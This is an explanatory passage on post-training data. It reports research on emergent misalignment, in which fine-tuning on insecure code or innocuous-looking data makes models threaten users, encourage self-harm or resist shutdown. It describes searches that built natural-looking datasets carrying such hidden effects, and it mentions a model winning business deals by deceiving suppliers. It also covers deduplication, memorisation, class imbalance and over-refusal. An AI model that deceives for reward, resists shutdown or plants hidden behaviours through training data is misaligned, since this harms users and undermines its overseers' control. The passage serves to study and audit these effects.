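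In one control, models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, which rules out coding data in general as the cause. In a second control, models trained on insecure code did not become misaligned when the user had requested the code for an educational purpose. Insecure code in the responses was therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the reason for the request mattered.

The training loss may explain this. If a user asks for code with a security flaw to show a class, a helpful model is already likely to write the flaw, so training has little to change. If the user asks only for working code, a helpful model gives the flawed answer a low probability. Training has to raise that probability, and one way to do that is to make the model more willing to harm users in general. The control result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

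Wrong answers in other subjects can have the same effect, as Ouyang and colleagues found with finance and law. Harmless data can also cause misalignment. In 2025, Woodruff fine-tuned models on unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos, and the models became misaligned.

### Competing explanations

One type of explanation is that the model adopts a different character. Pre-training exposes a model to text by and about many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and fine-tuning on insecure code might make the model more likely to act as a malicious character in any context. In support of this, a team at OpenAI found internal features that it linked to a misaligned persona and could use to steer the behaviour. Soligo and colleagues make the related proposal that models trained on different harmful datasets end up with much the same misalignment direction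 in their activations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* instead describes the process as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They expected prompts that resemble the training data to produce the most harmful answers, and tested this in four steps:

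1. They selected 822 real user prompts to which a harmful answer was plausible.
2. They ran the model on these prompts before the harmful fine-tuning and recorded its activations at a middle layer. They did the same for the training prompts and averaged those activations into a single central point.
3. They measured each test prompt's distance from that point as one minus the cosine similarity, a measure that is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.
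4. They fine-tuned the model, and a judge model scored its answers to the test prompts from 0 to 100 for harmfulness.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, so nearer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Without the harmful training, the correlation was −0.07. Li and colleagues calculated the correlations on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the best layer for each model, so distance would predict the answer to any single prompt less well. In the three advice datasets, but not in the insecure code data, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the pattern.

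The format of the data also mattered. In one version of the aesthetic dataset, the user asks what music the assistant likes. In another, the user asks for a Python function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence about recorder solos. Across the datasets rewritten this way, the code versions caused an average of 52.5% less misalignment than the advice versions, a difference that a developer who judged only the content would not have expected.

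Their results are also evidence against a single misalignment direction. For one model, the directions from bad medical advice and risky financial advice were similar (0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%.

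Their case against the persona explanation is weaker. They compared the fine-tuned models with models that were only given a system prompt telling them to be evil. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.75 for the fine-tuned models and −0.08 for the prompted ones, but the prompted models varied widely, from −0.66 to +0.69. The −0.66 came from Olmo 3.1, where fine-tuning produced about the same correlation (−0.65). A learned persona might also appear more readily in contexts that resemble its training, in which case the persona explanation would predict the distance result.

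Another limit is that distance helps predict where misalignment will appear, but not whether a dataset will cause it. Li and colleagues' main measure uses only the prompts, so a dataset with the same prompts and secure code in the responses would have the same distances. The two accounts are better treated as partial answers to different questions. The educational control suggests that the model learns something about intentions, and the distances show that what it learns doesn't spread evenly.

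The phenomenon is also less stable than the early demonstrations suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), response length explained most of an apparent effect in which a few good examples reversed misalignment almost at once. Once the lengths matched, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour. When Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of Betley and colleagues' eight test questions, without changing their meaning, the average harmfulness of the answers to a question varied by more than 50 points. A test that uses one wording for each question can therefore miss the effect or exaggerate it.

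Stopping training early or changing its schedule does not easily prevent misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that in most cases misalignment rose as the model learned the harmful data better, as measured by falling training loss, and that different learning schedules made little difference.

### Searching for datasets with surprising side effects

Before 2026, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with effects like these, and had built each by hand or found it by accident. Insecure code also doesn't look like ordinary training data. Ye and colleagues set out to produce many examples that do, and defined them by three criteria:

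1. Elicitation: training on the dataset makes the model show a chosen behaviour more often than before. A judge model scores answers to 75 to 96 test prompts, most of which don't mention the behaviour, and the average has to exceed the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the untrained model.
2. Naturalness: the dataset reads like part of a real post-training set. A judge model compares two datasets at a time, and many comparisons together give each dataset a rating, much like a chess rating.
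3. Surprisingness: someone who reads the dataset would not expect the behaviour. Other models read the whole dataset and try to predict its effect, and the more often they fail, the higher the score.

The eight behaviours were encouraging self-harm, treating drunk driving as normal, threatening the user, resisting shutdown, acting like a person from the nineteenth century, reacting emotionally to hostile users, favouring academic careers, and siding with a superior alien civilisation against humanity. Each dataset had about 150 prompt-response pairs.

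Ye and colleagues used four methods to find candidates. In the first, they started with short descriptions of datasets, had a language model write the rows, and fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, on the result. They kept the descriptions that scored best, made small changes to them and repeated the process. In the second, they trained a model to rewrite the responses in real data, rewarding it more for rows that would shift behaviour more. The other two methods came from research on subliminal learning. One was phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with the trait answers ordinary prompts and filters remove any answer that hints at the trait. In the other, they kept the rows of an existing dataset whose responses increased most in likelihood when a system prompt gave the teacher the trait.

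A search like this can find datasets that score well with its judges without meeting the criteria, so Ye and colleagues scored the final candidates with stronger models that the search had never used. Of 9,119 candidates, 6,575 still raised the target behaviour. Many of these were rated as natural as samples of the Tülu 3 data, while the insecure code often scored too low to fit on the charts. However, the 6,575 were selected only for raising the behaviour, so they also include datasets that look odd or have a predictable effect.

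One of the datasets for drunk driving includes advice on leftover chicken, a substitute for cumin in taco meat, and how to teach a child to carry the one when adding. After training on it, the model helped a user who was "the one with the car" plan a Saturday night, and suggested a makeshift bar with beer in the back seat. Its average score for the behaviour was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 without this training. The dataset's breezy reassurance (one answer about sausages begins "Yes, that'll work perfectly!") may partly explain the increase. Ye and colleagues had redesigned this test because an earlier version gave high scores to models that reassured users about anything.

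They then fine-tuned five other models, from the Llama and Qwen families, on the same datasets. In 72% of cases, all five models showed the behaviour more often than their base rates. 82% of the datasets affected Qwen3-14B, which is about eight times the size of the model used in the search. The effects therefore come largely from the data. Surprising effects carried over less often. Of the datasets whose effect all three model auditors missed, 53% affected all five models, compared with 84% of those whose effect the auditors predicted.

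### How well people and models predicted the effects

Ye and colleagues asked 25 machine learning researchers to read datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. They excluded four who failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets, typically after two or three minutes with each. They saw ten rows of each dataset at first and could open all 150.

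Ye and colleagues originally planned to count only the target behaviour as correct. After the study, they found that each of the 64 datasets also caused at least one other behaviour on the list, so they changed the rule to accept any behaviour that the dataset caused. This is fairer to someone who predicted a real effect, but it makes it much easier to guess correctly. The table gives the results under both rules, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the frontier model.

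| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |
| Any behaviour the dataset caused | 50% | 63% | 86% |

The stricter rule is more informative because 43 of the 64 datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown. Under the lenient rule, someone who always gave that answer without reading any rows would have scored 67% and beaten the researchers. The frontier model would have scored about 64% instead of 86% without the credit it got for answering "resisting shutdown" when that was not the target. It still did far better than the researchers under the strict rule, though one reason may be that it read every row.

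Both had an easier task than a developer would, since they knew each dataset had a side effect and could choose it from a list of eight. Ye and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to read each dataset and suggest up to four effects of its own. At least one suggestion fully matched the target for 19% of the datasets, and the best match was partial for another 37%. None matched at all for another 19%.

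The search selected for datasets that fooled language models, so these figures don't show how often an auditor would miss an accidental side effect or how common such effects are in practice. A real training set also has far more than 150 rows, and its other examples may weaken the effect or hide it.

### Stricter controls and failures on retraining

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the original is a weak test, because almost any fine-tuning changes behaviour a little. Ye and colleagues found that training on ordinary data was enough to pass their threshold for some behaviours. They suspect the rate of resisting shutdown is high because the original model tends to answer prompts about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and fine-tuning makes it engage with the prompts.

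For a second release, they added a better control by fine-tuning 40 models on random samples of 150 rows from Tülu 3. Each new dataset had to raise its behaviour at least three standard deviations above those models' average. They also revised the scoring instructions, replaced the judge and added ten behaviours. The second release has 6,915 datasets for 18 behaviours.

They retrained Qwen3-1.7B on 540 of these datasets, 30 for each behaviour. Only 66% met the stricter standard again, and just 75% exceeded the base rate. Some of this drop is expected with any cut-off, because some datasets pass it by luck the first time. The scores from the two runs correlated at 0.96, so the search had found real differences between datasets, but many of the effects were too close to the threshold to pass it reliably.

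Of the datasets where the target behaviour did reappear, 96% also caused at least one of the other 17 behaviours, and the average was four. A developer who fixed one side effect might therefore leave several others in place.

### Predicting side effects before training

An auditor model is the easiest method to adopt, since it needs only the data and a prompt. Its answers vary from one run to the next, so asking several times is worthwhile. A larger model is not always better. The main unknown is the rate of false alarms. For example, if 5 in 100 collections have a serious side effect, and an auditor flags 3 of those 5 along with a fifth of the harmless ones, the developer has 22 collections to investigate, of which 19 are harmless. Using the auditor may still be worthwhile, but only if the next check takes little effort.

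Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits. To find one, researchers give the model opposite system prompts, such as one for an evil assistant and one for a kind assistant, and take the difference between the resulting activations. They can then check how far the training responses lie along that direction compared with the model's own answers to the same prompts. This could find a trait that no single row expresses clearly, but only if someone has thought to build a vector for it. Persona vectors might also fail to carry over between domains. Li and colleagues found that their directions did not carry over from advice to code, although they extracted them differently, from models that were already misaligned.

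Other interpretability-based audits, such as the one in Bergen and colleagues' *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), look for patterns in how a model represents the training data, without starting from a list of traits. This may reveal unexpected features of the data, but not how training on them will change the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues' distance measure could help by showing which kinds of prompt to test first. Their more precise measure can't predict a new dataset's effects before training, because they fit it to the answers of a model already trained on the data.

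Alignment forecasting, which Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed in September 2026, trains a model to predict misalignment from training data. It needs many datasets with known effects, and the new collections provide thousands. These datasets are small and synthetic, though, and a forecaster trained on them might learn patterns specific to the search that produced them. A fair test would use side effects that developers found by accident, but few of those are public.

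A trial run is slower but relies less on theory. The developer fine-tunes a small model on the new data, fine-tunes others on the same amount of ordinary data, and compares them on a broad set of tests. The transfer results suggest that a small model can reveal much of what a larger one would learn. But Ye and colleagues chose their datasets for their effect on a small model, so the experiment provides little evidence about effects that appear only in large ones, such as learning to bluff a supplier in a negotiation too complex for a small model to follow.

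### What reading a dataset can establish

A careful reader can find what the examples demonstrate, such as an insecure answer, a lie to a supplier or a wrong dose, and is likely to understand the purpose of examples that openly recommend the behaviour. The reader needs to see the prompt and the response together, because in Betley and colleagues' experiment, whether insecure code was harmful depended on the reason for the request.

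Reading a dataset cannot rule out side effects. Fine-tuning on recipes and printer advice led small models to recommend drunk driving and self-harm, and models can pick up traits subliminally from lists of numbers. The outcome also depends on factors outside the dataset, such as what the model already associates with a format or tone. Reading also can't prove that a suspicious dataset is harmful, because a quarter of the retested datasets failed to raise their target behaviour above the base rate the second time.

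A reader's suspicions about the data are still useful for deciding what to test. Before training, the developer can write them down, along with any possible problems an auditor model flags, and add tests for each to a broader set chosen without this dataset in mind. The developer should train several models on the new data and several on the ordinary control data, and word each test question in several ways. If the models trained on the new data behave differently from the controls, the developer can remove one collection at a time and retrain to find the source.

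The Vending-Bench balances suggest that removing a whole collection can also remove a skill. A narrower repair for a case like Opus 4.7's would be to search the business rollouts for deals that the model won by deceiving someone, change the reward so that it no longer favours deception, and retrain. If the model were still dishonest after that, the cause would be something less visible than the lies in those deals.

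## Duplicates and over-represented easy cases

How often each kind of example appears is as much a part of the behavioural specification as what the examples contain. Suppose a fault in the shop's software stored one of the three refund denials five times. Every record would still be genuine, but the set would hold seven grants and seven denials. The model would then reach the lowest loss by granting half the requests instead of 70%.

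SFT minimises the average loss over the examples. If a set has N different examples and one of them appears k times, the average is

loss = (k × loss on the repeated example + sum of the losses on the others) / (N + k − 1)

The repeated example therefore has k times the weight of any other. Storing every example k times multiplies all the weights equally, so the optimum stays the same and the model only makes more passes through the same data. This difference between repeating some examples and repeating all of them partly explains why the results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether repetition does harm.

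### Repeating a small part of the pre-training data

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens came from text that the model saw once, and the other 10% came from a small random subset that it saw repeatedly. They varied the subset's size, so the number of repeats ranged from a few for the largest subsets to thousands for the smallest.

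The damage was worst in between. When an 800-million-parameter model saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, its loss on new text was nearly as high as a 340-million-parameter model's. Leaving out a tenth of the training data would have done much less harm.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the subset takes up capacity the model would otherwise use for the rest of the data. Training would favour this because, by their rough figures, it lowers the average loss. The larger model normally has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token, and one half its size about 2.2. If memorising the subset brings its loss to zero but makes the model as bad as the smaller one on the rest, the average is 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98, slightly better than 2.0. Very small subsets do less damage because they take little capacity to memorise, and large ones do less because a model can't memorise them after seeing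 them only a few times.

The damage was also worse for some abilities than others. With 3% repeated tokens, the models did no worse on ordinary text than models 15% smaller, but some did as badly as a model a third of their size at continuing a paragraph that the prompt had already repeated several times.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the earlier study with 20 training tokens per parameter as the standard, because that study predates current advice on how much data a model of a given size needs. Results were again worst at intermediate levels of repetition. The largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst when it saw the repeated documents about 155 times, and it then matched a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computing power. This gap looks larger than the rise in loss, which was 1.0% to 4.2%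 across the experiments, because at this stage even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of computing. The 67% is also approximate, since it comes from a curve fitted to six models.

### Repeating a whole fine-tuning set

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned base models on worked solutions thousands of tokens long, varying the number of examples but keeping the number of updates fixed. With 51,200 updates, a model could see 51,200 examples once or 3,200 examples 16 times. The table gives the results for Olmo3-7B in per cent. GPQA is the set of hard four-option science questions mentioned earlier, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The last two columns come from a separate GPQA evaluation with somewhat higher overall scores.

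| Passes × examples | GPQA | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA answers finished | Correct among finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 51,200 | 11.5 | 17.7 | 22.3 | 31 | 43 |
| 4 × 12,800 | 20.2 | 33.3 | 29.2 | 62 | 46 |
| 16 × 3,200 | 34.0 | 42.3 | 39.2 | 99 | 41 |

After a single pass, the model scored below the 25% that guessing would earn on GPQA, because most of its answers hit the 30,000-token limit before reaching a conclusion. With repeated passes, it learned to finish nearly all of them. Accuracy among finished answers hardly changed, going from 43% to 41%, so the gain may have little to do with better reasoning. But the single-pass model finished only about a third of the questions, and if those were mainly the easier ones, 41% on nearly all the questions would be a real improvement.

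The result also concerns a fixed number of updates, so it doesn't show that a small dataset is better than a large one. In a related experiment with solutions written by Qwen3-8B, 16 passes through 400 examples gave an average accuracy of 26.1%, while 16 passes through 1,600 gave 35.5%. More passes didn't always help either, as the average for Qwen3-4B peaked at 29.1% after eight passes and fell to 12.4% after 128. For most models, the gains stopped at about the point where the model's top choice matched nearly every token of the training solutions. Kopiczko and colleagues propose using this match as a signal to stop training.

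Hernandez and colleagues gave a thousandth of the data 100 times the weight of the rest, while Kopiczko and colleagues repeated every example equally often. The two experiments also measured different things. Loss on unseen solutions rose with repetition in the fine-tuning experiment too, so repetition did harm in both experiments if judged by loss, the measure Hernandez and colleagues used in 2022. But they had warned that higher loss need not mean worse performance on tasks.

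Pre-training studies suggest that repeating the whole corpus does little harm at first. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite earlier work in which about four passes did almost no harm, and *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) finds that the harm then grows faster than linearly with the number of repeats, particularly for larger models and smaller corpora. For fine-tuning, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that data could be repeated up to 64 times before models overfit. Accidental duplicates are closer to the 2022 design, since they affect only part of the set, but neither Kopiczko and colleagues nor the 64-repetition experiment tested partial repetition in fine-tuning.

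### Whether the gain survives further training

A reasoning model usually goes through more training after SFT. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, tested how repetition during SFT affects a model after that later training. He trained three copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the model's own correct solutions to maths problems, with 140 updates each. The first copy was trained on 579 solutions about eight times each, the second on 4,480 different solutions once each, and the third on the first copy's problems just as often but with a new solution each time. He then fine-tuned all three on a set of everyday instructions. The table shows the percentage of maths test problems they solved when the prompt made them reason first.

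| Training | Before the instructions | After the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 579 solutions, about 8 times each | 95.4 | 86.0 |
| 4,480 solutions, once each | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| The same 579 problems, new solutions each time | 94.6 | 95.0 |

A test before the second stage would have shown no difference between the three copies. Tripling the learning rate in that stage reduced the first copy's score to 59.3% but did not harm the other two. The third copy was trained on as few problems as the first, so the damage came from repeating the same text.

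The remedies are simple. Training on eight different solutions per problem prevented the damage, as did mixing some of the original solutions into a gentle second stage, at 6.25% of each batch. Training on 160 new reasoning examples afterwards restored nearly all the lost accuracy, so the model still had the ability. However, Sheikh used only LoRA, and the size of the drop varied almost fivefold between sets of repeated problems. Even the harsher stage did not harm a copy of the model that had seen its solutions about three times, so the two or three passes common in practice may be safe.

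### Finding near-duplicates

A program can easily find exact duplicates by computing a hash, a short fingerprint, of each example and comparing the hashes. Changing one comma changes the hash, so exact matching misses most of what a reader would call a duplicate. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that exact matching flagged 5.81% of 13,197 real user prompts from WildChat, one of the collections in Tülu 3, while MinHash, a method for finding near-duplicates, flagged 31.32%.

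MinHash estimates how much of their wording two texts share:

1. The program splits each text into overlapping pieces, for example every run of three consecutive words.
2. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of pieces they share divided by the number of different pieces in both together.
3. To avoid comparing whole texts, the program applies a hash function to every piece of a text and keeps only the smallest value. Two texts have the same smallest value with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity.
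4. It repeats this with, say, 64 hash functions. The share of matching values estimates the similarity.
5. To avoid comparing every pair, it divides the 64 values into eight bands of eight and compares only texts that agree on a whole band. This finds 99% of pairs with a similarity of 0.9 and bothers with only 3% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5.

The typical error in duplicate detection is to treat a small but decisive difference as trivial. Suppose two 100-word refund requests differ only in the month of purchase, and only one customer is entitled to a refund. The requests share 95 of 101 three-word pieces, a similarity of 0.94, so a threshold of 0.9 would mark them as duplicates. Avoiding such errors can take a lot of tuning. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a collection of scanned books whose makers chose the length of the pieces by trial and error, added rules to remove false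 matches, and checked 100 groups of matches by hand.

MinHash also misses paraphrased requests, so developers use embeddings, such as those from Sentence-BERT, to find them. SemDeDup, a common method, clusters the embeddings and looks for very similar pairs within each cluster (*A Survey of LLM × DATA*, 2025). Embeddings mostly reflect a text's subject, so the likely error is to merge texts that share a subject but need different answers, such as "Can I return this without a receipt?" and "Can I return this with a receipt?". Deduplication could also delete contrasting examples that developers added on purpose, such as questions that credit an invention to the right person.

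The choice of text to compare matters as much as the comparison method. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a tool for preparing post-training data that compares different fields for different kinds of task. If the shop compared only prompts, its ten identical refund requests would shrink to one, with whichever answer happened to come first. If it compared prompts and responses together, one grant and one denial would remain, and the model's best probability of granting would fall from 0.7 to 0.5. Deduplication removes accidental copies, but it also discards real information about frequency. Only the order numbers can distinguish ten customers who ask the same thing from one request saved ten times. It makes sense to store how many copies each surviving example had and to set its weight deliberately.

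### Duplication and memorisation

Repeated text is also easier to extract from a trained model. *Merlin* (2026) cites earlier work in which Lee and colleagues cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold by removing repeated passages from pre-training data, and Carlini and colleagues found that memorisation rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies.

Near-duplicates contribute to memorisation almost as much as exact duplicates. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted 100-token sequences into books, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them, and used the model's loss to guess which sequences it had seen. The chance that this test ranked a sequence from the training data above a new one was 0.59 with a single copy of each sequence and 0.90 with ten exact copies, where 0.5 means guessing. With ten copies, it was still 0.87 when they replaced four random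 tokens in each copy but the first. A filter that looks for 50 identical tokens in a row can miss such copies if the changes are spread evenly. Translated copies are even harder to detect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) traces one suspected case of memorisation to an Estonian medical text that appeared in the training data five times, along with translated versions in other languages.

Removing every duplicate would still leave some memorisation. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examined passages of at least 50 tokens that the open model Comma copied from its training data when it wrote freely. In 40% of cases, the opening of the passage occurred at least 100 times in the training data, but in 18% it occurred only once.

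The size of the corpus and the order of training matter too. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions into pre-training data between 0 and 256 times. A text repeated a given number of times was easier to recover from a model trained on 100 billion tokens than from one trained on 500 billion, and models could forget texts that appeared only early in training. A fine-tuning set is small and comes late, so both findings suggest that models will memorise it well. If the shop makes 16 passes through its support conversations, the model is trained on each customer's address at least 16 times, even if the file contains no duplicates. Copies that appear in both the training and test data also inflate test scores, which a later section covers.

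### When most cases are easy

Genuine examples can crowd out others just as copies do. Suppose the shop has 1,000 support tickets, of which 950 are routine and 50 need escalation to a manager. A model that never escalates is 95% accurate but misses all 50. Another model escalates 40 of those 50, but also 60 routine tickets. It makes 70 errors, so its accuracy is 93%, yet it is more useful to the shop. Recall and precision show the difference. Recall, the share of tickets needing escalation that the model escalates, is 0% for the first model and 80% for the second. Precision, the share of escalated tickets that needed escalation, is undefined for the first and 40% for the second.

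SFT on these tickets can produce the first model even if the data contains no errors. If the model can't distinguish the tickets that need escalation from the rest, it learns to give escalation a 5% probability on every ticket, and a system that always picks the most likely answer then never escalates.

The easiest fix is often to change the decision rule, which requires no change to the training data. Suppose a missed escalation costs the shop ten times as much as a needless one, and p is the model's probability that a ticket needs a manager. Escalating is then worthwhile whenever 10 × p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/11, or about 9%. This works only if the model gives higher probabilities to the tickets that need a manager.

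### Correcting for a change in frequency

The same ticket can deserve a different probability if escalations become more common. Suppose 5% of the training tickets needed escalation, but 20% do in use. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a ticket needs escalation are the odds for tickets in general multiplied by how much more common such a ticket is among escalations than among routine tickets. Only the first factor changes. It goes from 0.05/0.95 to 0.20/0.80, which is 4.75 times as high, so

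new odds = 4.75 × old odds

If the model gives a ticket a probability of 0.30, the old odds are 0.30/0.70 = 0.43. The new odds are 2.04, or a probability of 0.67.

The correction is valid if only the proportions of escalations and routine tickets have changed, and tickets of each kind still look like those in training. It fails if the extra escalations come from something new, such as a faulty product absent from the training data, or if the shop has changed its rules about which tickets go to a manager.

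Multiplying the odds by 4.75 can even make a good estimate worse. Suppose the shop takes on many business customers, whose tickets need a manager more often, and the model's input shows which kind of customer wrote each ticket. If business tickets need escalation as often as before, the model's probabilities already reflect the change in customers, and the multiplication would count it twice.

The starting probability also has to be right. When the model assigns tickets a 0.30 probability of needing escalation, about 30% of them should need it in data with the training proportions. Later preference training and the developer's changes to the data can distort these probabilities. Deduplication is an easily overlooked change that can shift the escalation rate unintentionally. If it shrinks 9,500 routine tickets to 4,000 and 500 escalations to 450, the escalation rate in the training set rises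 from 5% to about 10%.

### Problems that give no signal in reinforcement learning

An easy example still pushes the model slightly towards the given response in SFT, but it may not push the model at all in group-based reinforcement learning. The best-known group-based method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the model attempt each problem several times. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and its advantage is that reward minus the group's average. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

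If four of eight attempts are right, each right answer has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) explains that the advantages are still zero in the common version that also divides by the spread of the rewards, where a small constant prevents division by zero. The model then learns nothing from the reward, though any penalty for moving away from the starting model still applies.

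| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% |

*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) shows that, for the version without division, the total positive advantage in a group is greatest when half the attempts succeed. On the paper's set of hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, so most of them gave little or no signal. The paper's remedy is to give the model the opening of a reference solution during training, but not in the final test, and to adjust the length of that opening until the model succeeds at the desired rate.

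Developers can also drop the groups with no signal. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) tried this and concluded that it keeps the optimisation signal clearer, since groups with zero advantage otherwise dilute the average update. But those attempts have already been generated by then, so predicting which problems will be too easy or too hard uses less compute. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong negative correlation (−0.86) between the share of problems with no correct attempts and relative performance. This doesn't show how much the lost signal matters, because a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

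In the ticket example, a model that never escalates gets every attempt at a routine ticket right and every attempt at the others wrong. The advantage is then zero on every ticket, so the model doesn't change however many tickets it trains on. It has to escalate occasionally before reinforcement learning can reward it for doing so, which is one reason to include escalations in SFT.

The evidence on selecting SFT examples by difficulty is less direct. Kopiczko and colleagues compared training on solutions with correct and incorrect final answers. After 16 passes, the incorrect solutions gave equal or better results on two of the three tests and slightly worse results on the third. They suggest that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems, which may be more useful to learn from, but they did not match the two sets for difficulty. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization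 and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025), a model saw strings less often once it had learned them, and more often again if it forgot them. The model learned more evenly and more efficiently, though the experiments mostly used artificial languages.

### Reweighting, resampling and collecting more

Suppose the shop has 10,000 tickets, 500 of which need escalation, and wants the two kinds to count equally.

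| Method | Examples per pass | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give each escalation a weight of 19 | 10,000 | A few examples cause very large updates |
| Use 19 copies of each escalation | 19,000 | Nearly twice the computing, and more memorisation |
| Keep only 500 routine tickets | 1,000 | The shop discards 9,000 good examples |
| Collect 9,000 more escalations | 19,000 | At a rate of 5%, someone must read about 180,000 tickets |

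Weighting and copying give the same average loss, so the same model minimises both. In practice, a weight of 19 causes a large update whenever an escalation comes up, while copies spread the same effect over many updates. But copies also recreate the arrangement that did the damage in 2022, in which the model sees a small part of the data far more often than the rest. After three passes, the model has seen each escalation 57 times. Discarding routine tickets takes the least compute, and it is reasonable if most of them are near-copies of each other. Otherwise the model sees too little of the variety in routine requests and may escalate the unusual ones.

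These three methods mostly raise the model's probabilities, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. They add no information about which tickets need a manager. If the shop uses one of them, it has to undo this increase before treating the probabilities as real rates. Equal weighting multiplies the odds by 19, so an output of 0.50 corresponds to a probability of about 0.05 at the original rate. Applying the 9% threshold to the uncorrected figures would send far too many tickets to the manager.

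If a kind of escalation is missing from the first 500 cases, the model can learn to recognise it only from new cases that differ from those. *AutoSFT* (2026), which describes a system that revises its own fine-tuning data, gives an example involving instructions to repeat something. In one run, increasing the number of examples with the same template from 500 to 974 raised the score from 23.78% to 25.00%. In another, the system replaced about 12% of the data with 2,752 examples that varied the wording and order, and the score rose from 39.02% to 73.78%. This is not a controlled comparison, because the runs started from different scores and added different numbers of examples, but the difference between the gains is large.

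Instead of reading 180,000 tickets, the shop can search them for signs of trouble, such as a second complaint or a mention of a lawyer, and label only the matches. Searching finds the kinds of escalation someone already knows about, so the shop should also spend part of its budget on randomly chosen tickets. Staff or a language model can write new cases too, though model-written tickets will reflect the model's habits. Even a few hundred varied cases may help more than balancing the classes exactly. The final test should keep the proportions the shop expects in use and include enough escalations to measure recall. With only ten escalations, catching or missing one more changes recall by 10 percentage points.

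## Keeping refusal examples, and in what proportion

Refusals are usually a small part of a fine-tuning set, and a model that sees too few of them may comply with dangerous requests. But adding more often leads to over-refusal, where the model also refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. The best-known experiment on this trade-off dates from 2023.

### Adding safety examples to an instruction set

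In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) started with 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of model-written examples. They took 2,000 hostile questions from a dataset Anthropic published, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 write safe responses, most of which were refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to the Alpaca set and fine-tuned LLaMA and Falcon models on each mixture.

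Without the safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the mixture. Bianchi and colleagues concluded that 500 to 1,000 (2.4% to 4.8%) were enough to reduce harm substantially. General ability hardly changed. On BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, the smaller LLaMA model scored 77.2 without safety examples and 77.1 with 2,000.

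With 2,000 safety examples, or 9.1% of the mixture, the model was needlessly cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as where to shoot a photo. A rate of 50% on 50 questions has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the test can show a large effect but not exactly where over-refusal becomes a problem. The number and share of safety examples also rose together, so the experiment can't show which matters.

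The form of the training prompts also mattered. Models trained on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained on the same questions rewritten as instructions. An equal mixture of the two worked about as well as instructions alone. Even the model trained without safety examples usually gave a safe answer when asked for its opinion of a hateful claim, but it would still argue for the claim when told to. Refusal examples should therefore cover several forms of request.

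### Measuring over-refusal with paired prompts

The 50 questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test that measures over-refusal. The full version has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, including figures of speech, fictional settings, definitions and historical events. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The unsafe prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

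The table gives the percentage of prompts that each of five 2023 systems refused. A partial refusal combines refusing with answering, as when a model first condemns killing and then suggests ways to kill time at an airport.

| Model | Harmless, full refusal | Harmless, partial refusal | Unsafe, full or partial refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38.0 | 21.6 | 100 |
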